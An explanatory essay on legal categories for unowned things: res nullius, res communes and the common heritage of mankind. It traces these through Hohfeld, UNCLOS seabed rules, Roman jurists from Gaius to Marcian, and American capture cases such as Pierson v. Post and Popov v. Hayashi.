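# Res nullius, res communis and common heritage: how law classifies things that nobody owns

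## What does it mean to say that nobody owns a thing?

Much of property law sets out what owners may do with their property. A smaller body of law deals with things that have no owner, such as wild animals, the open sea, the air, a chair that somebody has thrown away, the Moon, and the minerals of the deep ocean floor. Lawyers sort these into three main categories. A *res nullius* (Latin for "nobody's thing") becomes the property of whoever first takes possession of it. A *res communis* ("common thing", plural *res communes*) is open to everyone's use, and nobody can own it as a whole. The common heritage of mankind ("humankind" in newer texts), a category added in the twentieth century, is an area that nobody may claim and whose resources an institution manages for the benefit of all humanity.

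Nobody owns the thing in any of these cases, but a person who takes it for that reason may become its owner in one case and commit a wrong in another. To see why, it helps to start with what an owner has.

### Ownership as a bundle of legal relations

In everyday speech "property" means the thing itself, the field or the watch. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers slide between this sense and a more accurate one, in which property is the set of legal relations that a person has with regard to the thing. Those relations hold between people, and three kinds of them matter most for unowned things:

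- A claim-right is a right that somebody else act or refrain, and it always comes with that other person's duty. If X has a claim-right that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off.
- A liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is the absence of a duty not to do something. A walker who finds a shell on the beach is at liberty to pick it up, to use the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005).
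- A power is an ability to change legal relations. A ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck puts the sailor under a duty that did not exist a moment earlier.

There is also the immunity, which a person has when somebody else lacks the power to change that person's legal position. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, owning a computer combines all of these. The owner is at liberty to use the computer and has a claim-right that everyone else leave it alone. The owner also has powers to let others use it, to transfer it and to abandon it, and an immunity against other people giving it away. Each of these has limits (nobody is at liberty to use a computer to break into someone else's), but ownership still combines them all.

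Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, objects that this "bundle" picture fails to account for the usefulness of the old distinction between rights *in rem*, which hold against the world, and rights *in personam*, which hold against particular people. The objection has some force, since a stranger walking past a parked car needs to know only that the car is somebody else's, and does not think about a separate duty to an unknown owner. But the bundle picture is hard to do without for unowned things, because some parts of the bundle can exist without the others.

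Hohfeld used a shrimp salad to show that a person can have a liberty without a claim-right. The salad's owners tell X to eat it if he can, but do not agree to keep out of his way. X now has a liberty to eat the salad but no claim-right that anyone let him. If one of the owners holds the dish so firmly that X gets nothing, X has suffered no wrong. Anyone who fishes in the open sea is in much the same position. Two crews may chase the same fish, and the faster crew does the slower one no legal injury by catching it first, as long as it does not ram the other boat. Hohfeld insisted that whether the law should protect a liberty against interference is a question of justice and policy, which the existence of the liberty does not settle.

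He also described how abandoning a thing ends the owner's interest and gives other people a liberty with regard to it and a power to acquire title by appropriating it. The law therefore still applies to a chair abandoned on the pavement. Any passer-by can acquire title to it by carrying it home, without anyone else's consent, and everyone else, who had been free to take the chair, then has a duty to leave it alone.

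### Four questions to ask of an unowned thing

Since there is no owner, the categories differ in how the law distributes liberties, powers and claim-rights among everyone. Four questions show the differences. The answers for common heritage follow the rules for the deep seabed, its main working example.

| | Res nullius | Res communis | Common heritage of mankind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the thing? | Anyone, until somebody takes it | Everyone | Everyone, for peaceful purposes and under the common rules |
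| Who may take parts of it? | Anyone | Anyone, within rules that protect other users | Only those who follow the managing body's rules |
| Who may acquire the whole? | The first taker | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who may complain? | Nobody before the taking; the taker afterwards | Anyone whom another person shuts out | The managing body, on behalf of humanity |

The last row gets the least attention but probably matters most. When a hunter shoots the only deer in a wood where anyone may hunt, the other hunters lose something but have no legal complaint, because none of them had a claim-right to the deer. With a res communis, others can complain of obstruction. Getzler's *Roman Ideas of Land Ownership* describes Roman court orders that protected access to common things and that anyone could request. Under common heritage, others can complain of the taking itself, even if the taker has obstructed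 nobody.

### A fish, the sea and a lump of metal

A fish in the high seas, far from any coast, is a res nullius. Nobody owns it, but a fisher who nets it becomes its owner, and the crew of the next boat, who were equally free to catch it, must then leave it alone.

The open sea is a res communis. A fisher may sail and fish in it for a lifetime without acquiring title to it. If the fisher strings a barrier across part of it to keep rivals out, that wrongs them.

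There are rules about catching the fish even though nobody owns it, so a boat that exceeds its catch limit may break the law. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the main treaty on the oceans, gives all states the right to have their nationals fish on the high seas, subject to the states' other treaty obligations, the rights and interests of coastal states, and duties of conservation. When states set catch limits, they must use the best scientific evidence they have and aim to keep stocks at levels that can produce the "maximum sustainable yield", roughly the largest catch that a stock can bear year after year.

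The same fish can fall under different columns of the table, depending on whether one counts "the thing" as the individual animal or the whole stock. A single fish is easy to capture, and the first taker may own it. A stock that ranges over an ocean is too diffuse for anyone to possess, so Rose (2003), in *Romans, Roads, and Romantic Creators*, suggests that it belongs with the air and the oceans among the res communes.

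Now suppose a polymetallic nodule, a lump of metal-bearing rock about the size of a potato, lies on the seabed below. If it is beyond national jurisdiction, it is in what UNCLOS calls the Area, where different treaty rules apply. No state, company or individual may appropriate any part of the Area. All rights in its resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, through which the treaty's parties control mining there, acts on mankind's behalf.

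The United Nations convention uses different words for a nodule before and after someone recovers it. On the seabed it is a "resource", which nobody can sell. Once recovered, it is a "mineral", which people can sell under the Authority's rules. Annex III adds that title passes on recovery "in accordance with this Convention", so a miner who lifts a nodule without following the treaty's rules gets no title that the parties may recognise. A fisher, by contrast, becomes the owner of a fish just by catching it. The Authority must also provide for an equitable sharing of the financial benefits of mining, whereas a fisher owes the rest of humanity no share of the catch merely because the fish came from a common sea.

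All this applies to the seabed only. UNCLOS leaves the status of the water above it as it was, so a ship can have every right to fish at a spot and none to touch the floor beneath. (Whether the seabed rules bind states that never joined the treaty is a matter of dispute.)

### Ownership is not sovereignty

"Nobody owns it" can also mean that a place belongs to no state, which is easy to confuse with the place having no owner. Ownership (*dominium* in Latin) is a right in a thing under some legal order. Sovereignty (*imperium*) is a state's authority over territory, including the authority to make the law under which people there own things. A Norwegian who buys a farmhouse in Italy becomes its owner, but the land remains Italian territory.

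Ownership and sovereignty can exist without each other. Under the German Civil Code, a wild bird has no owner while it is free, though Germany is sovereign over the wood it lives in. People may also own houses and fields under their own customs on land that is under no state's sovereignty, which international lawyers call *terra nullius*.

Article 137 of UNCLOS deals with sovereignty and ownership separately. It bars states from claiming sovereignty or sovereign rights over any part of the Area (the seabed beyond national jurisdiction), and it also bars states, companies and individuals from appropriating any of it. Without the second ban, a mining company could argue that it was only collecting minerals and claimed no territory.

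Other writers are less careful about the distinction between *res nullius* and *terra nullius*. Mickelson (2014), in *The Maps of International Law*, observes that scholars distinguish the terms but that most of the international-law literature uses them more or less interchangeably, and follows that usage. History may explain some of the confusion, because owning land and ruling people have not always been clearly separate. According to Getzler, Roman landowners were equals with no jurisdiction over one another, while English law long treated landownership as carrying political and judicial power over other people.

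Confusing ownership with the power to govern lets people reach conclusions they have not argued for. On land, the argument goes from "no state that we recognise governs here" to "nobody here owns anything", which turns a claim to govern into permission to take people's fields. At sea, it tends to go the other way, from "nobody can own the ocean" to "nobody may regulate what happens on it". That does not follow either, because UNCLOS requires states to take conservation measures that bind their own nationals on the high seas, where no state is sovereign.

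### The wide and the narrow sense of "res nullius"

The Latin phrase "res nullius" is similarly ambiguous. Roman jurists applied it to wild animals, fish and abandoned goods, which the first taker could keep. But as Getzler explains, they also applied it to temples, tombs and city walls, which had no human owner and which nobody could ever acquire. The phrase can therefore mean anything without an owner or, more narrowly, only those ownerless things that the first taker may keep.

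Using both senses in one argument can lead to a false conclusion. The thing has no owner, so it is a res nullius; a res nullius goes to the first taker; therefore the first taker may have it. The first step shows only that the thing is a res nullius in the wide sense, but the second is true only in the narrow sense. The same reasoning would have allowed a Roman to acquire a city gate by taking it, because the gate had no owner, but Roman law did not permit this. It is clearer to keep "res nullius" for the narrow sense and to call other things without an owner "unowned".

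### Who decides that there is no owner?

Disputes about unowned things, whether a wreck, a continent or the Moon, repeatedly raise two questions: what follows from a thing having no owner, and who decides that it has none? The examples of the nodule and the city gate show that a person has a right to take an unowned thing only if some further rule grants it.

On the second, the answer depends partly on nature and partly on what governments can do. Rose uses the term "impossibility argument" for the claim that things like air are res communes because nobody can fence them. Rose thinks the argument still has some force, but that it is weakening as governments get better at measuring, keeping records and enforcing. Since 1990 the United States has capped certain kinds of air pollution and issued limited, tradeable rights to pollute. Australia and New Zealand have created tradeable rights in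 portions of some fish stocks. Ideas are an even clearer case, since an author who publishes a book cannot physically stop others from copying it, but copyright law gives the author control over copying. Rose describes intellectual property law as turning res communes, which nobody could own, into res nullius, which have no owner yet but can acquire one.

The nodule is the opposite case, but it supports the same conclusion. A miner with the right machine can pick it up, hold it and keep others from it, so nothing in its physical nature makes it impossible to own. The treaty's parties nevertheless agreed that taking it should not be enough to make it the miner's property. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, whom Getzler discusses, concluded more generally that law and public opinion in each society determine which things people can appropriate, and that the answer can change from one day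 to the next. Durkheim also traced all property back to religious taboo, a theory that Getzler notes still lacks empirical support, but his point about law and public opinion does not depend on it.

But if law decides whether a thing has an owner, the answer depends largely on whose law it is and who enforces it. Rose's largest example of a res nullius is the public land of the American West before 1934. The land officially belonged to the United States, but in practice the first settlers to arrive could take the parts they wanted for mines, farms and timber, and they often ignored the prior claims of Native Americans.

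## How did Roman law sort the things that nobody owns?

The Latin labels come from Roman textbooks that classified tombs, city walls, the sea and the fish in it. Gaius, in his *Institutes*, a course for law students from the second century AD, divided things by whether gods or people had the right to them. Marcian, a jurist who wrote some decades later, divided them according to whom they belonged to, and the standard list of common things is his. The two schemes are not fully compatible, and scholars still disagree about whether Marcian's common things were ever a real legal category.

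### Gaius: things of the gods and things of people

Gaius opens his second book by separating things inside private wealth (*patrimonium*) from things outside it. He then introduces a second division, which he calls the leading one, between things under divine right and things under human right.

No private person can own sacred, religious or holy things. Sacred things, such as temples, are under divine right because the Roman people have consecrated them to the gods above. Consecration requires a law or a decree of the senate, so a man cannot make a shrine sacred by dedicating it on his own authority. A grave is a "religious" thing, devoted to the gods below. A private person can create one by burying a body in his own ground, provided that the burial is his responsibility. City walls and gates are "holy", and Gaius puts them under divine right only to a certain extent.

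The words "his own ground" matter because land in the provinces belonged to the Roman people or the emperor, and individuals had only possession or use of it. Most authorities thought that a burial there did not make the ground religious, apparently because only an owner could permanently take land out of ownership. Gaius says, however, that people should regard such ground as if it were religious.

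The penalties survive in the *Digest*, a collection of extracts from jurists that the emperor Justinian published in 533 and Scott (1932) translated as *The Digest or Pandects*. The jurist Pomponius wrote that anyone who climbed over a city's walls faced death, and he recalled the story that Remus died for trying it at Rome. In Scott's translation, Ulpian adds that nobody could repair the walls or place anything on them without permission from the emperor or the governor. The ground under a temple stayed sacred even after the building was gone.

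Ulpian also counted free persons among the things that belong to nobody. He was listing the subjects of interdicts, which were orders from the praetor, the magistrate in charge of the courts, and one such order, in Scott's translation, required somebody to produce a free person in court. (War was an exception to the rule that nobody could acquire a free person. Gaius held that free men whom an enemy captured became the enemy's slaves.)

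Things under human right usually have an owner, but Gaius gives an exception. When somebody dies, the goods in the inheritance belong to nobody until an heir accepts. Hermogenian wrote that the law often treats the inheritance itself as an owner, so anything that a slave belonging to it receives in the meantime becomes part of the inheritance. But a slave needed a master's personal order to accept another inheritance, and an inheritance could not give one, so the slave could not accept until there was an heir to give the order.

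Gaius divides things under human right into private things, which individuals own, and public things (*res publicae*), which belong to the whole community rather than to any individual. Calling a thing "nobody's" can therefore also mean that no single person owns it.

None of these things goes to the first taker. Gaius brings in fish, birds and deer elsewhere, where he explains how people acquire ownership.

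### Marcian's list of common things

Marcian's scheme, unlike Gaius's, has a separate place for the sea. He wrote that some things are common to all by natural law, some belong to a community such as a city, some belong to no one, and most belong to individuals. The common things are the air, running water, the sea and therefore its shores.

Marcian's third class, things that belong "to no one", is *res nullius* in the wide sense. The examples in the surviving extracts are sacred, religious and holy things, not wild animals such as fish or deer.

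Three centuries later, Justinian's commissioners reused Marcian's division in a student textbook that had the force of law. *Justinian's Institutes* (Scott, 1932) lists the same four common things. It adds that the shore reaches as far as the highest winter tide, that nobody owns it, and that it is under the same law as the sea and the earth or sand beneath the sea. The opening sentence also includes a fifth class, public things, which the *Digest*'s version of Marcian lacks. The Ames Foundation's lecture outlines, *Roman Law*, show the classification as a tree. Holy and religious things have their own branch, and the first taker can acquire only things on the branch "of no one". The tree is tidier than Justinian's text, where sacred, religious and holy things also "belong to no one".

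Scholars disagree about why Marcian's list has no class of public things. Dursi (2023), in *Le res communes omnium di Marciano*, believes that Marcian did distinguish common from public things, and that the compilers of the *Digest* left out the word "public" because it had appeared a few lines earlier, in an extract from Gaius. Raffaele Basile, whose view Dursi reports, thinks that Marcian had dissolved the public class and divided its contents between things common to all and things that belong to cities. Dursi replies that Marcian soon afterwards calls almost all rivers and harbours "public", which would be odd if he had just abolished the class. Dursi's reading seems better, though it depends on a guess that the compilers cut the word.

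Common and public things differed most clearly in the rules on building. On public land, a builder needed permission by statute, by the praetor's edict, or from the senate or the emperor. Even with permission, the building became public, and the builder paid a regular charge to the treasury. On the shore, anyone could in principle build, and the building belonged to whoever put it up. Neratius, a jurist of around AD 100, held that a man who builds on a river bank does not own the house, although he would on a beach. Similarly, an island that rose from the sea went to the first person to occupy it, while one that formed in a river went to the landowners along the banks.

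River banks were privately owned but open to public use. The adjoining landowner owned the bank and the trees on it, but anyone could land a boat there and tie a rope to one of the trees.

Running water is the hardest item on the list to classify, because Marcian calls it common and then calls most rivers public. *Fresh Water in Roman Law* notes that his phrase for it, *aqua profluens*, occurs only three times in the *Digest*, twice in a discussion of lawsuits over rainwater. It concludes that Roman categories for fresh water were neither clearly defined nor mutually exclusive.

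Dursi argues that Marcian meant his list of common things to be complete, not a set of examples. When Marcian lists the things that belong to cities, he names theatres and stadiums "and similar things", but he adds no such words to the list of common things. He also includes the shore only because the sea is there, which Dursi takes as a sign that he chose his words carefully.

This is possible, but the evidence is weak, because it rests on a phrase missing from a passage from which, on Dursi's own account, an editor had already removed a whole class. The shore could also be evidence against it. If Marcian included the shore because of the sea's status, he was reasoning from a principle that might cover other things too. Even the contents of the list are not quite certain. Dursi notes Paola Lambrini's finding that "air" is missing from the oldest manuscripts of the version of the *Digest*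 used in medieval Bologna. Other passages support including it, since both Ulpian and Celsus, a jurist of the early second century, compare the sea with the air as something common.

### A common sea and ownerless fish

The jurists distinguished common places, such as the sea, from the loose things in them, which were *res nullius* in the narrow sense. A fisherman could therefore own his catch but not the sea, and the rules of capture determined how firm a hold he needed. The same distinction applied to birds in the air and to gems and pebbles on the beach, which, according to the jurist Florentinus, become the finder's at once.

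Dursi thinks the first layer explains the second, in that the fish is free to take because the sea is common. He points out that a fish in a private pond belongs to the pond's owner, and a gem on private land to the landowner. This seems right for gems, but it cannot be the whole explanation for wild animals, because Gaius held that it makes no difference whether a man catches them on his own land or somebody else's. Under that rule, a deer in a private wood has no owner until someone catches it.

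A landowner could keep hunters off his land. The emperor Antoninus Pius told a group of bird-catchers that it was not reasonable to catch birds on other people's land against the owners' will, and Ulpian agreed that an owner could stop them from entering. An inland hunter might therefore be free to take any deer in the district but have no lawful way to reach one. The sea's common status dealt separately with access, by ensuring that nobody had the right to keep others out.

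The oldest surviving statement of the scheme is a comic argument in *Rudens*, a play that Plautus wrote around 200 BC. A fisherman called Gripus pulls up a chest from a shipwreck in his net and wants to keep it. He tells his challenger, Trachalio, that no fish belongs to him while it is in the sea, but that those he catches are his. Nobody else claims them or asks for a share, and he sells them openly in the market as his own goods. He says the sea is certainly common to everyone, and argues that the chest must also be his because it came out of the same sea in the same net.

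The argument works for fish, which had no owner before Gripus caught them, but not for the chest, whose owner had lost it in the wreck without giving up ownership. Dursi writes that everything found on a common thing was a *res nullius*, but his own comment on Gripus shows that this cannot include lost property.

Dursi goes further, arguing that ordinary Romans must have known the rule about the sea and the fish some three centuries before the jurists who discuss it, because a comic writer needs an audience that understands the joke. He infers that the category of common things began as custom and that the jurists only refined it. The lines show that "the sea is common to all" was a commonplace by Plautus's time and that Gripus could expect people to agree about fish, but not that anyone yet had a list of common things or could sue to protect them.

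### A house on the beach

Catching fish leaves others as much sea to swim in, but a house on the beach occupies part of the beach. The jurists had to decide whether the builder could own that part when everyone was entitled to use it.

In Roman law, the owner of land also owned whatever anyone built on it. That rule couldn't settle who owned a building on the shore, because the shore had no owner. A fisherman could put up a hut there, and the jurists also allowed much more substantial structures. Pomponius wrote that if someone drove piles into the sea and built on them, the building immediately became his, because a thing that belongs to no one goes to the first person who takes it.

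Neratius gave the fullest reason. He said the shores are public in a different way from the Roman people's own assets. They resemble things that nature produced and nobody has yet owned, much like fish and wild animals. He thought that once a building on the shore is gone, the ground returns to its former condition, as if nobody had ever built there, provided that it is still recognisable as shore.

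Neratius's comparison of the shore with wild animals has some merit, although at first sight it turns the common shore into a *res nullius*. A hunter who catches a deer owns it only while he keeps it. Once it has escaped and recovered its natural freedom, the next person may take it. A plot of beach is rather like the deer, because the next person may take it once the house on it is gone.

Marcian reached the same result with a different comparison. Builders on the shore become owners even of the soil, he wrote, but only as long as the building stands. If it falls down, the place reverts as if by *postliminium*, the rule under which a Roman who came home from captivity recovered his old legal position, and if another man builds there, the soil becomes his. Nor did long use help the first builder. Papinian held that a man whose shore building had collapsed could not rely on his years of possession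 to keep out somebody who had since built on the same spot. He said the same of a man who had fished alone for years in a side channel of a public river. (Temples worked the other way round, since their ground stayed sacred after the building had gone.)

Dursi doubts that the builder's right was ownership. The jurists never use the technical phrase for full Roman ownership in these cases. They say that the building "becomes his", and they let the builder use the interdict that protected possession. Dursi calls this a peculiar kind of possession that never became ownership, because ownership would have let one person exclude everyone else permanently. But Marcian does call the builders owners (*domini*) of the soil, so it may be simpler to say that they had ownership that ended automatically. On either view, the builder has the plot only while the building stands.

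The builder also had to respect everyone else's use. Celsus wrote that the sea, like the air, is open to common use, and that piles belong to the man who sinks them, but that nobody should allow this if it would make the use of the shore or the sea worse. Pomponius wanted the builder to get a decree from the praetor first, and said that others could stop him by force if his work inconvenienced them. Ulpian, by contrast, thought that a neighbour had no right to forbid the building, though the neighbour could demand security against threatened damage. Elsewhere Ulpian gives a test that partly reconciles the two views. A person whom a breakwater would harm can have an interdict against it, but if it harms nobody, the praetor should protect the builder.

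The shore could become private property one plot at a time, but only where the remaining users were no worse off. The comparison with fish leaves out this limit, since a fisherman wrongs nobody by catching a fish that others wanted.

### When a villa owner sent the fishermen away

Rich Romans who built villas on the coast sometimes objected to people fishing in front of them. Fishermen from Formiae and Capena took the matter to the emperor Antoninus Pius, who reigned from 138 to 161. He replied that nobody could keep them from the shore, as long as they stayed clear of houses, other buildings and monuments. Ulpian reports that emperors had very often ruled that nobody could be stopped from fishing, but that owners had taken to barring people from the water in front of their houses without any right to do so.

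A fisherman had two remedies, and Dursi shows that they dealt with different wrongs. If the villa owner built something that spoiled the use of the shore or the sea, the fisherman could ask the praetor for an interdict, which ordered the owner to stop and probably also to remove what he had built. Anyone could apply, although a person who had suffered actual harm took priority. The main interdict, as *Private and Public Interest in the 'Interdictum ne quid in loco publico'* explains, covered public places of every kind, and the jurists extended it to the sea by analogy. Another kept rivers open to shipping, and the early jurist Labeo proposed a version for the sea to protect harbours, anchorages and shipping routes.

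If the owner had built nothing and only turned the fisherman away, the fisherman had no structure to complain about, but he could bring the *actio iniuriarum*, the action for an outrage against a person. Gaius lists it among the actions in which the claimant sues only for a penalty, so a successful fisherman got money for the affront and did not have to prove that he owned the sea or any fish in it. Ulpian contrasts this with a privately owned lake, where the owner could keep anyone from fishing.

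In the terms that Hohfeld later used, the fisherman had both a liberty to fish and a claim-right that nobody obstruct him. According to *Mare commune omnium est* (2021), this personal action became possible alongside the interdicts because the idea of a sea that belongs to everyone replaced an older idea of a sea that everyone uses.

### Neither head nor tail?

For much of the twentieth century, many Romanists thought that things common to all were not a real category. In a letter about an inscription, published in 1889, the historian Theodor Mommsen had remarked that the class had neither head nor tail. Others added that it was a philosopher's idea with no practical effect. Giuseppe Branca began to reverse this view in a book of the early 1940s, which argued that Marcian's scheme was genuine classical law. But in 1979 Ubaldo Robbe put Mommsen's phrase into the title of a large book and also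 called the category "pseudo-Marcian". Mario Fiorentini, who published a study of rivers and seas in Roman law in 2003, and Dursi have since followed Branca.

The critics have a point that the category is untidy. Only Marcian sets out the list, other jurists call the shore public, Celsus assigned it to the Roman people, and the interdicts came from the law of public places. Dursi, however, takes the interdicts as evidence that common and public things differed, since the jurists would otherwise not have needed an analogy. Marini (2024), in *On the effectiveness of the protection of common things*, notes that jurists had discussed the "public nature" of the sea from several angles before anyone had fully worked out the category, so its boundaries were probably drawn late.

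The charge that the category had no practical effect is much weaker. Emperors used it to decide real disputes between fishermen and villa owners, and Ulpian relied on it to give the fisherman an action. Celsus had already described the sea and the air as open to common use about a century before Marcian, so neither Marcian nor Justinian's editors invented the core of the list. It is unclear whether the jurists started from the category and worked out the rules, or had the rules first and Marcian then named what they had in common. The second seems more likely, and it fits Dursi's view that the whole classification grew out of custom.

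Dursi explains that the category was meant to stop anyone from using what nature had provided for everyone's survival in a way that excluded others. In the English version of this argument, included in *Common (and Collective) Property* (Aličić and Minale, 2024), Dursi contrasts this "paradigm of inclusion" with the exclusion on which private property rests. But Dursi and Fiorentini both warn against equating the Roman category with the modern idea of "commons", and Dursi thinks it would be unhistorical to apply Marcian's category today. Hugo Grotius, however, used these Roman texts in 1609 to argue that no state could own the ocean.

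## What must a first taker do to become the owner?

Everyone in Plautus's comedy agrees that Gripus owns the fish he has caught, but it is harder to say when a fish, or anything else, counts as caught. A hunter may see, chase, wound and corner a deer before he seizes it, and a rival could take it first at any of these stages.

In Roman law, a person became the owner of an unowned thing by taking physical control of it with the intention of keeping it as his own. He needed no ceremony or witness. Roman lawyers called this *occupatio*, or first possession. Gaius sets out the rule in paragraphs 66 to 69 of the second book of his *Institutes*, and Justinian's compilers opened title 41.1 of the *Digest* with a longer version. Gaius based the rule on "natural reason" and thought that all peoples shared it, so a foreigner could rely on it even though the formal Roman conveyances were only for citizens.

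### Which ownerless things can a taker acquire?

The first element covers only some of the things that nobody owns. Accursius, a thirteenth-century professor at Bologna whose notes became the standard commentary on Roman law, counted seven ways in which a thing can be nobody's, in a passage translated into English in the Ames Foundation's *Glossators*. A taker can acquire a thing that is wild by nature, abandoned, or so long buried that nobody remembers its owner, though he may have to share what was buried. He cannot acquire sacred things, unaccepted inheritances or free persons, which Gaius and Ulpian had already called nobody's. Nor can he acquire a sick slave whose master has thrown him out, who becomes a free citizen under a law of Justinian's.

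Farmyard birds still belong to their owner after they escape. If a man's geese take fright and fly out of sight, then in Scott's translation anyone who keeps them for gain commits theft.

An island that rises in the sea has never had an owner, so it is a simple case, though a rare one. Enemy property is a stranger case, because the enemy's cattle and silver had owners under the enemy's law. Gaius held that whatever Romans took from an enemy became theirs by natural reason, and a medieval note in the Ames Foundation's *Commentators* treats this as another case of *occupatio*. But such property was "unowned" only in the sense that Roman law did not protect its owners. Whether a thing had an owner therefore depended on whose ownership a Roman court would recognise, and the same problem arose on a larger scale when Europeans claimed inhabited land.

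### How firm a hold?

Proculus, a jurist of the first century AD, was asked whether a wild boar caught in a trap belonged to the trapper if a passer-by had pulled it out and carried it off. He considered whether it mattered who owned the land, whether the trapper had permission to be there, and whether the boar could have struggled free by itself. He then reduced these questions to a single test, whether the boar had come into the trapper's power. Even with this test, some medieval jurists thought that nobody owned the boar until somebody took it out of the trap, while others thought the trapper owned it as soon as it could no longer get loose.

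Roman jurists disagreed about when a hunter came to own an animal he had wounded. Trebatius, a jurist of Cicero's time, thought the hunter owned it as soon as he had wounded it badly enough to be able to catch it, and for as long as he kept up the chase. On his view, anyone who took it during the chase for his own profit was a thief. Most jurists thought the hunter owned it only once he had caught it, because many things can happen before then. Gaius and Justinian both sided with the majority.

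Hunters seem to have preferred Trebatius's view. Accursius noted that custom followed it, and under Lombard law a man who shot a stag kept his claim to it for twenty-four hours after he had left it. A stranger who found a wounded animal and killed it could take the right foreleg and seven ribs, if he made clear that he had acted with good intent. If he hid the animal instead, he owed six gold coins to the man who had wounded it.

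Seeing a thing first was usually worth even less than wounding it. Justinian gave gems on the beach to their "finder", but the medieval jurist Azo insisted that the finder had to pick them up. (Some jurists made an exception for treasure and gave it to the first person who saw it.)

A captured animal that escapes becomes ownerless again once its owner loses sight of it, or can still see it but would find it hard to pursue. The same rule applies to bees. A swarm that settles in a man's tree is not his until he puts it in a hive, and a swarm that leaves his hive stays his only while he can see it and easily follow it.

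Pigeons and some tamed deer regularly leave and come back, so if ownership ended when an animal went out of sight, their keeper would lose them each time they left. The jurists held instead that such animals still belong to their owner for as long as they intend to return. Because that intention can't be observed, the jurists treated an animal as having lost it once it gave up the habit of returning.

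It is less clear whether the taker must act lawfully. The Roman texts do not settle who owned a deer if the hunter caught it on land the landowner had forbidden him to enter. Some medieval jurists said the trespasser did not own the animal. Bartolus, the leading Italian jurist of the fourteenth century, accepted that he did, and that the landowner's remedy was to sue him for the affront.

### Intention and buried treasure

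A man who lifts a stone off a path to clear the way controls it but does not acquire it, because he does not want to keep it. The jurists argued more about the opposite case, in which somebody wants a thing but does not control it, such as a landowner who knows that treasure lies buried in his field. Neratius and Proculus thought that he possessed the treasure as soon as he intended to, because his intention made up for what was missing in his physical control. Sabinus thought that he possessed it only once he had dug it up. Paul, who reports the dispute in the *Digest*, agreed with Sabinus.

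Paul also defined treasure as money deposited so long ago that no memory of it survives and it no longer has an owner. Money hidden for safety or out of fear was not treasure, and taking it was theft.

The emperor Hadrian, who reigned from 117 to 138, decided who should get treasure. A man who found it on his own land kept all of it, as did one who found it by accident in a sacred or religious place. If he found it by accident on somebody else's land, he and the landowner took half each. The same split applied if the land belonged to the emperor, the treasury or a city.

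Hadrian's rule gave half of a treasure found on another man's land to a finder who came across it by chance, but nothing to one who had dug for it on purpose. A hunter's effort usually earns him ownership of a wild animal, but here searching disqualified the finder, probably because rewarding it would have encouraged people to dig up their neighbours' land. The rule also stretches *occupatio* by giving the landowner half of something that only the finder has taken.

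### A fox, a whale and a baseball

American judges have faced the same questions and have sometimes consulted the Roman texts. Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on waste ground. Jesse Pierson, who knew about the chase, killed the fox while it was in view and carried it off. A jury awarded Post 75 cents, but in *Pierson v. Post* (1805) New York's Supreme Court of Judicature reversed the judgment.

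In Pierson v. Post, Justice Tompkins held for the majority that chasing a fox gives the hunter no right to it. The hunter must deprive it of its natural liberty and bring it under his control. He can do this by catching it in a net or trap it cannot escape, or even by mortally wounding it and continuing the pursuit. Tompkins mainly wanted certainty, because he expected endless quarrels if hunters could sue over any animal they had merely seen or flushed from cover. Pierson might have been unkind to take the fox Post was chasing, but he had done Post no legal injury.

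Tompkins relied on Justinian, although his remark about mortal wounds is much closer to Trebatius than to the view that Justinian adopted. (Nobody had wounded the fox before Pierson arrived, so nothing turned on this.)

Justice Livingston, dissenting, would have sent the question to a panel of sportsmen, who he thought would have ruled for Post at once. He argued that farmers wanted foxes killed because they preyed on poultry, but that nobody would keep hounds and ride all day if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end. He would have given the fox to a pursuer who was within reach of it or had a reasonable prospect of catching it.

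In *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), the federal District Court in Massachusetts used the custom of a trade to decide who owned a whale. Whalers from Provincetown, on Cape Cod, shot fin-back whales with bomb-lances from open boats, because the animals swam too fast for harpoon and line. A dead fin-back sinks and rises one to three days later, sometimes miles away. By local custom it belonged to whoever had killed it, whom other whalers could identify by the mark on the lance. Anyone who found it on a beach sent word to Provincetown and usually received a small reward.

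Ghen killed a whale on 9 April 1880. Three days later a man called Ellis found it on a beach 17 miles away and, instead of sending word as custom required, sold it at auction to Rich, who took the oil. Ghen had never touched the whale and had lost sight of it at once, so he would probably have lost under the Roman majority's rule. Judge Nelson upheld the custom and awarded him $71.05. Ghen had done all that anyone could to appropriate such a whale, and Nelson thought the industry would end if any chance finder could take the proceeds. He also noted that the custom affected few people and that the whole trade had accepted it for years. Ellis and Rich did not know who had killed the whale, but they could have known from the wound that it was a professional.

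The most valuable object in this line of cases is the baseball that Barry Bonds hit into the crowd at San Francisco's stadium on 7 October 2001 for his 73rd home run of the season, a record. According to Charlish, Major League Baseball owned the ball until Bonds hit it, then gave up ownership. Alex Popov stopped the ball in the webbing of his glove, but a crowd threw him to the ground before he could secure it. The crowd also knocked down Patrick Hayashi, who had done nothing wrong, and he picked up the ball. A cameraman filmed the scramble, but nobody could tell from the film whether Popov would have held on to the ball.

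In *Alex Popov v. Patrick Hayashi* (2002), available in WikiLeague's online baseball archive, Judge McCarthy found that Popov had not gained full possession of the ball because he could not prove that he would have kept control of it. But he could not prove this because people had attacked him. McCarthy therefore gave him a "pre-possessory interest", a qualified right for someone whom others unlawfully stop after he has taken significant steps towards possessing an abandoned thing. He declared that Popov and Hayashi had equal interests in the ball and ordered them to sell it and divide the money equally.

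The auction house had predicted a price of $1 million to $2 million. The Associated Press reported a winning bid of $450,000, or $225,000 each, and Hayashi's share was to go on lawyers' fees. Time (2007) put the price at $517,500, which is exactly 15 per cent more and so probably includes the auctioneer's commission.

### Choosing between the tests

| Test | What the winner has done | What other people can observe | Main difficulty |
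|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit (Livingston) | Found the animal and nearly caught it | A chase, but not whether it would have succeeded | It is unclear when the right begins |
| Wounding (Trebatius; Tompkins, if the wound is mortal) | Done most of the work | A wound, but perhaps not how bad it is or who inflicted it | The animal may still get away |
| Capture (most Roman jurists) | Finished the work | An animal in a hand, net or cage | A rival can step in at the last moment |
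| Trade custom (*Ghen*) | Whatever the trade treats as enough | A sign such as a marked lance | Outsiders may not know the custom |

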